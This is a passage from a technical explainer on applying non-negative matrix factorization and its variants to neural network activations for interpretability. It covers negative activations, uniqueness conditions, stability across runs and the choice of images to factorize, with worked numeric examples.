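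If v = (1, 0.5, −1) in the worked example, factor 1 changes the score by 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 per unit of its coefficient, and factor 2 changes it by 1 × 0.5 − 3 × 1 = −2.5. Their average coefficients are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25, before any constant. The classifier is therefore using a difference between the parts, even though the activations are their sum. For this class, the first principal component is closer to what the classifier computes than either NMF factor. NMF still has an advantage for explanation because it separates the pattern that raises the score from the pattern that lowers it.

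Effects can also cancel within a single factor. With v = (1, −2, 0), factor 1 has an effect of 2 − 2 = 0, even though the class depends on both of its channels. NMF groups channels that are active together, even if they push the prediction in opposite directions, so a factor with no apparent effect may combine two strong, opposing effects.

ReLU discards some information before NMF begins. A detector that narrowly failed to respond, with a value of −0.1, and one that received strong evidence against its feature, with a value of −8, both output 0. Later layers that receive the rectified output cannot distinguish the two cases either, so the lost information does not matter for studying what the layer passes on to them. But explaining how the layer arrived at its output requires examining the values before the ReLU.

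### Activations that can be negative

Many newer networks replace ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, whose outputs are slightly negative for negative inputs. The lowest output of GELU is about −0.17 and that of SiLU about −0.28. Transformers, now common in vision as well as language processing, also pass information between layers as sums of many contributions. These sums can be negative whichever activation function the network uses.

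Researchers have adapted NMF to such activations in three main ways.

| Method | What it computes | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping, then NMF | max(A, 0) ≈ HW | H ≥ 0, W ≥ 0 |
| Semi-NMF | A ≈ HW | H ≥ 0 |
| Convex NMF | A ≈ HGA | H ≥ 0, G ≥ 0, and each row of G adds up to 1 |

#### Clipping

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) define NMF as factorizing the activations after applying ReLU to them. This ReLU changes nothing if the layer already ends in one. Directly after a GELU, it changes each entry by at most 0.17. That is small compared with a strong activation, but many such changes can add up in the next layer's weighted sums.

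Clipping negative values to zero can destroy information in a transformer's running sums. The rows (1, −4) and (1, 0) become identical, and a row such as (−3, −2) becomes all zeros. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that preprocessing activations for NMF may distort their structure. The share of the sum of A's squared entries that comes from negative entries gives a quick indication of the damage. If that share is large, even a perfect factorization of the clipped matrix would describe only part of what the network computed.

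#### Semi-NMF

Semi-NMF drops the non-negativity constraint on W but keeps it on H. A factor's channel weights can then be positive or negative, but its coefficient at each position is still either zero, where the factor is absent, or positive, where it is present to some degree. At a given rank, semi-NMF's best fit is at least as close as NMF's, because every NMF solution also satisfies the looser constraints.

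However, contributions can now cancel within a channel. The factors (3, 1) and (−3, 1) add up to (0, 2), so a zero in A no longer shows that any factor is absent. Non-negativity also no longer holds the edges of the cone in place. In the worked example, replacing W₁ with W₁ − 0.1W₂ = (2, 0.9, −0.3) and W₂ with W₂ − 0.1W₁ = (−0.2, 0.9, 3) widens the cone slightly. It still contains all four positions, so the error remains zero, but the first position now has coefficients of 1.01 and 0.10 instead of 1 and 0. Users of semi-NMF often add a preference for zeros to limit this freedom.

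Semi-NMF can also be criticized as still too strict, because it requires H ≥ 0. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that some concepts lie on an axis with two meaningful ends, such as positive and negative sentiment. Non-negative coefficients either split the axis into two directions or lose one end of it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that splitting uses two entries of the dictionary, the counterpart of W, for every such axis. Both papers are about sparse autoencoders, but the same reasoning applies to any method that requires H ≥ 0. Still, someone reading heat maps may prefer two maps, one for each end, to a single map with negative regions.

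*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applied semi-NMF to a model that writes captions for images. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues collected the model's internal representation of a word such as "dog" across many pictures and computed 20 factors, with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. They found typical images for each factor, and found typical words by decoding the factor through the model's output layer. One factor for "dog" represented hot dogs, and others represented black dogs or long hair.

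They then took the strongest factor for each test image and measured how well its words matched the image with CLIPScore, an automatic measure of image-text agreement. Semi-NMF scored 0.610 for "dog", against 0.519 for random words. A simple baseline, which used the largest representations in the data as its dictionary, scored 0.546 for "dog" but beat semi-NMF for "bus", by 0.667 to 0.634.

Semi-NMF had a clearer advantage in how distinct its factors were. On average, the word lists of two "dog" factors overlapped by 9% for semi-NMF, 37% for the simple baseline and 50% for k-means. PCA had almost no overlap, but its words generally matched the images less well. These results support semi-NMF as a compromise between PCA and k-means. They don't isolate the effect of non-negative coefficients, because Parekh and colleagues also added the sparsity penalty.

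Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) ran the most extensive test on language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, using the MLP layers of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. An MLP layer processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, so each row of A holds the activations for one token and each column corresponds to a neuron. After fitting, they kept only the largest weights in each factor, up to a fixed percentage, which ties the factor to a limited group of neurons.

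Each factor's influence on the model was tested by amplifying it while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. On this test, semi-NMF with 100 factors scored higher than sparse autoencoders at every layer tested in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and it often matched or exceeded a supervised method that used labelled example sentences. It was roughly level with publicly available sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts in text.

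They also tried each factor with its sign reversed, since some factors suppress a concept, and kept the best result across both signs and seven strengths. The scores therefore reflect each factor's effect under favourable settings.

One of their experiments supports the objection that adding more of a non-negative factor can remove evidence for something else later in the network. Factors for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the output scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Sunday raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores for the other six days by 0.4 to 2.0.

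Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 factors at a time and did not systematically compare starting points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that semi-NMF can compete with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

#### Convex NMF

Convex NMF restricts semi-NMF by requiring each row of W to be a weighted average of rows of A, so W = GA, where G contains the weights. It allows negative activations because rows can be averaged whatever their signs. If A is non-negative, W is too. G also shows which positions or examples contributed to each factor.

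The edges of the cone can then no longer extend into regions without data. However, convex NMF cannot isolate a pattern that never occurs on its own. It would find the exact factors in the worked example because (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) are rows of A. If A contained only the positions (2, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 3), which both mix these patterns, every permissible factor would lie between the two mixtures, while ordinary NMF could also return the patterns themselves. At a given rank, the error of convex NMF is also at least as large as that of semi-NMF.

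In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) used convex NMF because their networks' GELU functions produce negative activations. They first divided each video into tubelets, regions that extend over space and time, and averaged the activations in each. They then used convex NMF to group the tubelets from all the videos into concepts. Their printed formula averages the columns, but their tubelets are in rows, so following it literally would average channels instead of examples.

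They tested the result by removing concepts in order of estimated importance. A lower score means the ranking correctly put the influential concepts first. For VideoMAE, a video transformer, the score was 0.094 with their method and 0.157 when they replaced the tubelets with random crops but kept their way of estimating importance. This supports using tubelets, but it does not show whether convex NMF was a better choice than semi-NMF or clipping, because they did not vary the factorization.

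## When is the factorization the only one possible?

The factors can always be reordered or rescaled without changing the product HW. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call an exact factorization A = HW essentially unique if these are the only possible changes.

Without the non-negativity constraint, no factorization with two or more factors would be essentially unique. As Fu and colleagues point out, any invertible k × k matrix Q gives another one:

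HW = (HQ)(Q⁻¹W)

Non-negativity rules out every Q that puts a negative number into HQ or Q⁻¹W. If the remaining choices of Q only reorder or rescale the factors, the factorization is essentially unique. Otherwise, a heat map is one of several equally accurate descriptions of the same activations. Even an essentially unique factorization recovers parts of objects only if the activations are sums of contributions from those parts.

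### One matrix with many answers

Suppose four positions have the activations (2, 1, 1), (4, 2, 2), (1, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 4). The factors (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) reproduce them exactly, but other factors do too. We can subtract a third of the second factor from the first, which gives (5/3, 2/3, 0), and compensate by adding a third of the first factor's coefficients to the second's. We can also replace the second factor with (0, 1/2, 5/2) by subtracting half of the original first factor from it and adjusting the coefficients similarly.

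| Row of A | Coefficients for (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) | Coefficients for (5/3, 2/3, 0) and (1, 1, 3) | Coefficients for (5/3, 2/3, 0) and (0, 1/2, 5/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1/3 | 1.2, 0.4 |
| (4, 2, 2) | 2, 0 | 2, 2/3 | 2.4, 0.8 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.6, 1.2 |
| (3, 2, 4) | 1, 1 | 1, 4/3 | 1.8, 1.6 |

All three versions have zero error, and so do infinitely many versions between them. If the positions form a 2 × 2 grid, the second factor's heat map has an empty top row in the first version and no empty positions in the other two. We therefore can't tell from the activations alone whether the second concept is present at the top of the image.

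The matrix from the earlier worked example, with rows (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3), does not allow such a change because both edges of its wedge lie on the boundary of the non-negative region. Here there is a gap between the data and the boundary on each side, and each edge can lie anywhere in its gap.

Gillis and Rajkó give a simple necessary condition for uniqueness. If a factorization is essentially unique, no factor uses all the channels that another factor uses, and no factor is present at all the positions where another is present. Meeting this condition guarantees uniqueness when there are two factors, but not when there are three or more, because more complicated exchanges between factors may be possible.

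A failed test may matter little in practice. The largest multiple of W₂ that one can subtract from W₁ is the smallest ratio of their weights, W₁ⱼ/W₂ⱼ, among the channels that W₂ uses. In the new example the ratios are 2, 1 and 1/3, so the limit is 1/3. If the limit were 0.001, this exchange would hardly change the first factor.

### Factors that appear alone

H is separable if each factor has at least one position where it is present and all the others are absent. W is separable if each factor has a channel that no other factor uses. An exact factorization in which both matrices are separable is essentially unique. The earlier matrix meets both conditions, since (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) each contain only one factor, and the first and third channels each belong to only one factor.

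In the first version, some positions in the new matrix contain only one factor, but both factors use all three channels. Such pure positions are therefore not enough to make ordinary NMF unique.

If H is separable, the factors are easier to find, because every row of W occurs among the rows of A, apart from its scale. A program can then look for rows that are not mixtures of other rows, instead of searching all possible directions. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) gives an algorithm that does this in polynomial time, so the NP-hardness of general NMF doesn't apply. For the new matrix, such a search returns (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3). It excludes the other versions by assumption, because it only considers activations that occur.

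Separability suits some remote sensing data. Fu and colleagues explain that some satellite images contain "pure pixels", which cover a single material such as water or soil. Separability is a strong requirement in many other applications, so mathematicians looked for a weaker one.

### The sufficiently scattered condition

The weaker condition allows every position to be a mixture, provided that the mixtures are varied and lopsided enough. It uses a cone in the space of coefficients, which has one axis per factor:

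C = {x ≥ 0, with x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k − 1) ‖x‖}

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x. C is a round cone that fits inside the non-negative corner and touches each of its walls. H is sufficiently scattered if non-negative combinations of its rows fill C and extend slightly beyond it. Formally, the second condition means that no rotated or reflected copy of the non-negative corner, other than the corner itself, contains all the rows of H.

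With three factors, this condition can be drawn as a picture. Dividing each row of H by its sum turns it into a point in a triangle. A position with one factor is at a corner, a position with two is on an edge, and a position with all three is inside. C becomes the largest circle that fits in the triangle. Separability requires a point at every corner, while sufficient scattering only requires the polygon around the points to enclose the circle and extend somewhat beyond it near the corners.

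For example, suppose each position contains two of the three factors in the proportion 3:1, and all six such combinations occur. The six points form a hexagon that encloses the circle, so H is sufficiently scattered even though no factor appears alone. The threshold is 2:1, so with proportions of 3:2 the hexagon cuts through the circle and the condition fails. Rescaling the factors changes these proportions, but the condition only has to hold for one choice of scales.

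The main theorem is that an exact factorization is essentially unique if H and W are both sufficiently scattered. For W, the points are channels instead of positions, and each channel's coordinates are its weights in the k factors. With two factors, C fills the whole non-negative corner, so being sufficiently scattered is the same as being separable.

Checking the condition is NP-hard in general. A necessary requirement that is easy to check is that each factor must be absent from at least k − 1 positions and have zero weight on at least k − 1 channels. A factorization with ten factors and thousands of positions can easily have enough zeros in H to meet this requirement but still fail the condition because the zeros are in the wrong places.

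### When only some factors are fixed

Even when a factorization is not unique as a whole, one of its factors can appear in every exact alternative. Gillis and Rajkó prove that a factor does so if it appears alone at some position and the other k − 1 factors remain linearly independent when restricted to the channels it does not use. They assume that the k factors are linearly independent and that their columns of H are too.

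In one example, the factors are (2, 1, 1, 0, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3, 2, 2), and each appears alone somewhere. The first factor has zero weight in the last two channels, where the second and third have the weights (2, 1) and (2, 2). These pairs are not multiples of each other, so the first factor is fixed up to scale. The second and third factors are not fixed, because one can subtract a little of the first from either of them.

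Without the last channel, the first factor is no longer fixed either, because the factors (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) reproduce the same positions and include none of the three original factors. Whether a factor is fixed can thus depend on a single channel. Reporting which factors are fixed would help with interpretation, since a wheel factor may be fixed even when the factors for road and sky are not.

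### Choosing the smallest volume

When several exact factorizations exist, an additional criterion can choose between them. Minimum-volume NMF selects the factors that span the least volume, measured by the determinant of WWᵀ, which usually draws them towards the data. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) fixes the scale by making each column of H add up to 1. It proves that, for the factorization to be unique, only H then has to be sufficiently scattered, while the rows of W just have to be linearly independent.

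In the new example, the determinant is 1,920 for the patterns (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), and about 5,333 when (5/3, 2/3, 0) replaces (2, 1, 1). The criterion therefore selects the first pair, which a search for pure positions also finds. This choice reflects a preference built into the method, so the criterion would give the wrong answer if the network really combined (5/3, 2/3, 0) and (1, 1, 3).

*Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) reports the same guarantee for a method that maximizes the volume of the coefficients instead of minimizing the volume of the factors. Volume criteria also suit semi-NMF, where no non-negativity constraint limits the factors. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) claims the first necessary and sufficient criterion for uniqueness in semi-NMF.

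These results assume that HW equals A exactly. However small the noise, some matrices satisfy the sufficiently scattered condition but have a minimum-volume answer far from the true factors. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) fix this in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* by replacing √(k − 1) in the definition of C with a smaller number p, which makes the cone larger and the condition stricter. At p = 1 the condition becomes separability. The 3:1 mixtures above satisfy it down to a p of about 1.30, compared with 1.41 for the ordinary condition.

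If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered factors is at most proportional to the square root of the noise. When H is close to separable, the bound improves to a term proportional to the noise plus a term for how far H is from separable. However, the maximum noise allowed contains a factor of 1/k^4.5, where k is the number of factors, so doubling k divides the maximum by about 23 through this factor alone. The maximum also falls to zero as p approaches √(k − 1).

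This is an important theoretical advance, but it gives little assurance that the factorization of network activations is unique. NMF's relative error of 0.57 on ResNet-50 is hard to call a small disturbance. The theorem also requires the coefficients at each position to add up to 1, so weak and strong activations would first have to be put on a common scale. Fu and colleagues warned in 2017 that such rescaling may amplify noise.

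### When does a position show only a wheel?

For feature maps, separability means that some position contains only the wheel factor. A photograph with a visible wheel may not provide such a position, because in a deep layer the activations at the centre of the wheel may also depend on the mudguard, the road and much of the car. Other factors are absent there only if the channels do not respond to these surroundings or if the wheel fills the whole area that affects the activations.

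If the mudguard and road affect the channels in the same way around every wheel, one factor can describe all three together. That factor appears alone, so this case is also pure in the mathematical sense. The factor may even be essentially unique, but "wheel" would be too narrow a name for it.

Parts that always occur together cause a different problem. Suppose factor 1 stands for car bodywork and factor 2 for wheels, and wherever the wheel factor is present, the bodywork factor is present too. Then

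H₁W₁ + H₂W₂ = (H₁ − εH₂)W₁ + H₂(W₂ + εW₁)

for any number ε. If the bodywork coefficient is at least half the wheel coefficient at every such position, ε can be anything up to 0.5 without making a coefficient negative. The wheel factor can therefore absorb up to half of the bodywork pattern, and the fit stays the same. Positions where a wheel appears without bodywork would prevent this exchange.

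*A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) studies images that combine every version of each part with every version of the others. Even these images can have more than one factorization. For example, a set of drawings might show a figure with four arm positions and four leg positions, in all 16 combinations. The torso appears in every drawing, so it can be assigned to all the arm factors, to all the leg factors or partly to each.

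W has to meet similar requirements. A channel that responds only to wheels would help make W separable, but a polysemantic channel, or one that detects round edges in general, contributes to several factors. Sufficient scattering is more realistic than separability here, because factors can share channels as long as the mixtures vary enough.

### How much do the zeros from ReLU help?

Zeros in A help make the factorization unique. When the factorization is exact, they force zeros in H and W, which both separability and sufficient scattering require. But the number of zeros is a poor guide to uniqueness, although the poster by Collins and colleagues states that the problem becomes less ill-posed as the number of non-zero activations falls.

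The non-unique matrix keeps all its alternative factorizations even if we add seven channels that never respond, which makes 70% of its entries zero. A matrix without any zeros can have an essentially unique factorization. For example, suppose the rows of H are the six orderings of (3, 1, 0), and six channels have the same orderings as their weights in the three factors. Every activation is then at least 1, but the factorization is essentially unique because both H and W are sufficiently scattered.

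ReLU therefore makes the conditions easier to meet without guaranteeing them.

### Why two runs can disagree

NMF can give different factors for reasons other than non-uniqueness. *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2013) lists NP-hardness and ill-posedness as separate difficulties of NMF. NP-hardness makes good factorizations hard to find, and ill-posedness means that many may be equally good. The factors can also vary with the choice of images.

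| Cause | What differs between runs | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Non-uniqueness | H and W, but not HW | A further criterion, such as minimum volume |
| Local minima | HW, and usually the error | More starts and longer runs |
| Sampling of images | A itself | More images and repeated sampling |

When two runs on the same A give clearly different factors, comparing their products HW helps to tell whether the factorization is not unique or the optimization fell short. H and W are always exact factors of their own product, even if that product approximates A poorly. If the two products are nearly the same, the factorization is not unique, and a better algorithm can't resolve the difference. If the products differ, at least one run may have stopped early or reached a local minimum, though two different products can also fit A equally well.

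### A practical check

A simple check starts with about ten runs of NMF on the same matrix from different random starts, not SVD-based ones, with enough iterations for the error to level off. After setting aside runs with a clearly higher error, one matches the factors of each pair of runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, use a score that, for two sets of factors W and W′, reads

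S(W, W′) = max over π of (1/k) Σⱼ cos(Wⱼ, W′π(j))

where π pairs each factor in one run with a different factor in the other, and cos is the cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently. Repeating the procedure on random subsets of the images, with the same layer and k, shows how much the factors also depend on the sample.

The average can hide important changes. In the non-unique example, the first two versions score about 0.95 because one factor has a cosine of 0.91 with its counterpart and the other is unchanged. Yet only the unchanged factor has a different heat map, because its coefficients went from 0, 0, 1, 1 to 1/3, 2/3, 1, 4/3. The check should therefore also compare the columns of H. To compare runs on different images, one can hold each W fixed and compute coefficients for a common set of new images.

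High cosines also need a baseline. The original factors (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) represent different patterns but have a cosine of 0.74, because non-negative vectors can't point in opposite directions. Shuffling the channel weights within each factor of one run and matching again gives a rough idea of the cosines expected by chance.

It then helps to report each factor's typical cosine with its matches, the share of runs in which it reappears, and its strength. An explanation should not rely much on a factor that changes from run to run. Reappearance is weaker evidence about uniqueness, because the algorithm may keep returning the same solution out of a wide range of possible ones. Gillis and Rajkó note that reruns can help detect non-uniqueness but generally do not reveal all the possible solutions.

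### Measurements on networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ran such a test on 162 vision models, most of them convolutional. For each model, they computed the pairwise similarities of 22,248 images in the penultimate layer, then factorized the resulting matrix with symmetric NMF, in which both factor matrices are the same. They used five random starts per setting, and 50 factors for the main comparisons. The median agreement between runs of the same model was 0.84 in squared cosine, or about 0.92 in ordinary cosine.

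This is encouraging, but the test favoured stable results because Mahner and colleagues chose a setting of the similarity measure for each model partly because it made the factors more stable. Their factors also describe whole images, so the result may not hold for factors computed from positions in a feature map.

Human raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the factors that recurred least in other models, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. However, the factors that recurred least contributed about as much to reconstructing the similarities as the others. A factor that appears in only one network may therefore still describe a substantial part of what that network computes.

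In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues changed only the random seed over four runs. One type of sparse autoencoder had a stability score of about 0.5 on activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer. The researchers interpret this as roughly half the concepts surviving and the rest being replaced. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every concept had changed considerably, so scores for individual factors are more useful. Classical methods, which in their experiments included semi-NMF and convex NMF, were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

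Differences in strength can explain part of the variation. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) compared five sparse autoencoders with 4,096 concepts each. Their mean similarity was only 0.16, but the concepts with the most energy matched almost perfectly. NMF users typically compute far fewer factors, so their averages are probably higher. The result still supports reporting each factor's strength alongside its stability.

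In a 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues factorized activations from different subsets of 1,000 images and found NMF more stable than PCA. Since both the images and the run changed each time, the test does not separate the effect of sampling from that of local minima or non-uniqueness. Running NMF from several starting points on each subset would make it possible to separate them.

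## Should one image, one class or a mixed collection be factorized?

A factor is a direction that many rows of A share, so the choice of images determines which factors NMF can find. Suppose a photograph of a car produces only the rows (2, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 6). A single factor, (2, 2, 3), reproduces both exactly. If a second photograph adds the row (2, 1, 0), an exact fit needs two factors. One has to be (2, 1, 0), but the other can be (2, 2, 3), (0, 1, 3) or anything in between. If a third photograph adds the row (0, 1, 3), the second factor has to be (0, 1, 3). NMF then represents the car as a sum of two parts instead of a single whole, although the first photograph's activations haven't changed.

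The main methods differ in which images they combine and in what they treat as a row.

| Work | Images in one factorization | One row of A |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | a single image | one position |
| Collins and colleagues (DFF) | a set with something in common, from five images to about two thousand | one position |
| Zhang and colleagues (ICE) | images of one class | one position |
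| Fel and colleagues (CRAFT) | images that the network assigns to one class | the average over one crop |

### One image

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its factors neuron groups and computes them separately for each image. The demonstration code described earlier, which finds six groups in a picture of a dog and a cat, uses GoogLeNet's mixed4d layer. For an image 224 pixels wide, this layer has 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels, so A has only 196 rows. Before synthesizing the icons, the code sorts the groups from left to right by the position of their highest coefficients, only to make the display easier to read.

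The program also estimates how much each group contributes to the scores for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". It multiplies the group's part of each activation by the gradient (the rate at which the score rises with that activation) and adds up the results.

| Group, from left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
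| Tiger cat | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

The first two groups provide most of the support for the Labrador, and the fifth provides the most for the cat. The third counts against both. These numbers are linear estimates, so removing a group could change the scores by different amounts.

Olah and colleagues argue that each image needs its own groups, since the groups are meant to explain the network's behaviour on that image. This has a clear advantage when there are only a few groups, such as six. All of them describe that image, and an unusual object in it is less likely to be left out in favour of things that are common in other images.

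The drawback of factorizing one picture at a time is that the second group in one picture has no particular relation to the second group in the next. A single picture also shows each part in only one pose and one light, so a group on the dog's head could stand for heads in general or for this head in shadow, and the 196 rows aren't enough to tell which. Olah and colleagues suggest that directions with a consistent meaning across images could be especially helpful for understanding several examples or comparing models.

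They also propose factorizing gradients or attributions instead of activations. Activations describe what the network detected, gradients describe what would change its output, and attributions, which they compute as activations multiplied by gradients, describe what produced the present output. A similar adjustment of the matrix can make one layer's groups fit those of another.

The earlier example of a class with channel weights (1, 0.5, −1) shows how much this choice matters. If the layer feeds an average and a linear classifier, the gradient at every position is those weights times the same constant. Factorizing the gradients would then return one factor, whatever the picture showed. The attributions do depend on the picture. Leaving out the constant, activations of (2, 1, 0) give attributions of (2, 0.5, 0), and activations of (0, 1, 3) give (0, 0.5, −3). The negative entry rules out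 ordinary NMF, but semi-NMF can handle it, and so can NMF after splitting each channel into a positive and a negative column.

### A set of related images

For the second factor to mean the same thing in every image, the images must share one W. Collins and colleagues get a shared W by stacking the rows of all the images into one matrix.

Some of their sets are very small. One contains five photographs of the Taj Mahal, and the factors still pick out matching parts of the building. Five images with 14 × 14 positions provide 980 rows, which is plenty for three or four factors. However, these sets come from iCoseg, where the photographs in each set show the same objects on a single occasion, although the viewpoint, lighting and pose vary a great deal. Photographs of five different buildings would be a much harder test.

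A factor can occur in only some of the images. People appear in 60% of the motorbike photographs that Collins and colleagues used, and when four factors are used, one marks the people. In their photographs of a gymnast, the fourth factor marks the beam. Both factors mark things that recur across the pictures but are not part of the object that defines the set.

With a single factor, DFF usually marks the whole common object, but Collins and colleagues warn that it may mark the background instead. The squared error does not favour the foreground. If a lawn covers most of each dog photograph and produces strong, similar activations, a lawn factor can reduce the error more than a dog factor.

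### One class at a time

Zhang and colleagues computed a separate W for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and each of the 200 bird species in the CUB photo dataset. They reason that most positions in images of one class show part of the same kind of object, such as a dog's eye, mouth or ear, so the frequent directions should correspond to those parts.

Factorizing each class separately keeps the number of factors manageable. In one study with human participants, ten factors per class were enough to provide candidates for explanation. A single factorization of all 1,000 classes would need far more than ten to separate dogs' ears, aeroplanes' wings and everything else. Separate factorizations also let a rare dog breed have its own factors, even if the collection contains many more photographs of cars.

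But factors from separate factorizations of different classes are not matched to each other. The third factor for Labradors and the seventh for beagles may both represent floppy ears, and nothing in either factorization links them. They may also differ for reasons unrelated to ears. If Labradors' ears always appear with short fur and another breed's with long fur, each ear factor can include some of that fur.

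Putting all the factors into one large W doesn't solve this. Ten factors for each of 1,000 classes make 10,000 directions, but the ResNet-50 layer that Zhang and colleagues used has 2,048 channels, so many of the directions must be linear combinations of others. If two ear factors are identical, a total coefficient of 3 can be split between them as 3 and 0, or as 1 and 2, without changing the fit. One can instead match factors across classes by cosine similarity, or factorize a mixed collection from the start and accept a larger k.

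A class-by-class factorization also doesn't show which factors set the class apart, because A contains no other classes. Grass may be a prominent factor for cows, sheep and golf balls. One can check whether it distinguishes cows by applying the cow factors to images of other classes and comparing the coefficients, as long as the residuals are not much larger for those images.

### Crops chosen by the network's prediction

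Fel and colleagues also work on one class at a time in CRAFT, but they define the class by the network's predictions instead of the true labels. To explain "shovel", they gather the images that the network classifies as a shovel, whether or not they contain one. They want to understand the network, not the people who labelled the data, and they point out that using only correctly classified images could hide biases and failures.

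In their opening example, a ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential factors resemble dirt, which is common in photographs labeled shovel, and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. The moon's surface and the astronaut's suit apparently produced activations similar to those for dirt and ski pants.

The two ways of choosing images can give noticeably different sets. The ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues tested misclassified 23.85% of ImageNet's validation images. Choosing the images that the network predicts to be shovels includes other objects it mistook for shovels, but leaves out shovels it classified as something else. A user who wants to know why the network misses shovels has to add those missing images.

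CRAFT takes random crops, enlarges each to the network's input size, and averages each crop's activations into one row of A. ACE, the earlier clustering method, cut out irregular segments and filled the surroundings with a constant value, which can produce artefacts. Fel and colleagues expect rectangular crops to cause fewer problems because modern networks are often trained on crops.

Averaging preserves an exact factorization. If every position in a crop is a weighted sum of the same factors, then the average is too, and its coefficients are the averages of the positions' coefficients. For example, a crop with the positions (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3) has the average (2, 1.5, 1.5), which is one unit of (2, 1, 0) plus half a unit of (0, 1, 3).

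However, averages are more mixed than the positions they come from. In this crop, each position contained a single factor, but the average contains both. Rows that contain only or mostly one factor help make a factorization unique, so averaging tends to make the factors less certain. Small crops partly offset this, because a crop that shows only a wheel may again contain a single factor.

Cropping also changes the scale. In a crop a quarter as wide as the photograph, a wheel reaches the network four times larger than it would in the full image. A factor computed from such crops may describe details too small to produce the same activations in the original. Fel and colleagues also apply their factors to full images, so it is worth checking whether the residuals are larger there than on the crops.

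### Does grass at the top count as different from grass at the bottom?

Fel and colleagues also defend averaging over positions by claiming that ICE treats grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts. Since reordering the rows of A leaves the factors unchanged, this can happen only if the network's channels respond differently to the same grass in different places.

Padding can cause this. Near the edge of the grid, a convolution needs values from outside it, which most networks set to zero. Suppose a channel computes the value at each position minus the value above it. On a uniform lawn where every value is 1, it outputs 0 everywhere except in the top row, where it outputs 1 − 0 = 1. After ReLU, this channel marks the top edge of the image. Each later 3 × 3 convolution can carry the signal one position further down.

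Context can have a similar effect without any information about the frame. Grass near the top of a photograph is usually further from the camera, so its texture looks finer, and it often borders trees or sky. A deep layer may respond to those surroundings. A factor for distant grass would then describe a difference in what the picture shows, even though its heat map always lit up near the top.

There is good evidence that convolutional networks register position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) placed a small picture in one cell of a black grid and trained a network to identify the cell from the channel averages alone. The network was right every time, even with 49 cells. Randomly shuffling the channels before the final classification reduced accuracy with zero padding to 21.4%, so the position was encoded in which channels were active. But because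 this network was trained to report positions, the experiment doesn't show that the channels of an ordinary classifier also encode them.

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) addresses the question more directly. According to Islam and colleagues, the study kept a trained network fixed and added only a small module to read out position. The module could read position at many stages of the network, and zero padding was a major source of this information. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that zero padding supplies more position information than padding that reflects, repeats or wraps the values at the edge.

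Islam and colleagues also tested whether a network relies on such channels. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, they ranked the 2,048 channels by how much their averages changed when the image was flipped left to right. Switching off the top 500 lowered the network's score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 74.0% to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random channels lowered it only to 70.5%. Flipping also mirrors the objects, but rankings that compensated by flipping the network's detectors gave a similar pattern. Street scenes have a predictable layout, so position is probably more useful there than for classifying dogs.

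None of these experiments factorized activations, and position may affect activations enough for a classifier to detect it but far too little to split a factor. Suppose grass produces (6, 3, 0) at the bottom of the image and (6, 3, 1) at the top, with equally many positions of each. A simple classifier could separate the two perfectly using the third channel, but describing both with one factor leaves a squared error of only about 0.5% of the sum of the squared activations. NMF would use a second factor for this difference only if using it elsewhere didn't reduce the error more. A split is therefore most plausible when position strongly affects many channels or when k is large.

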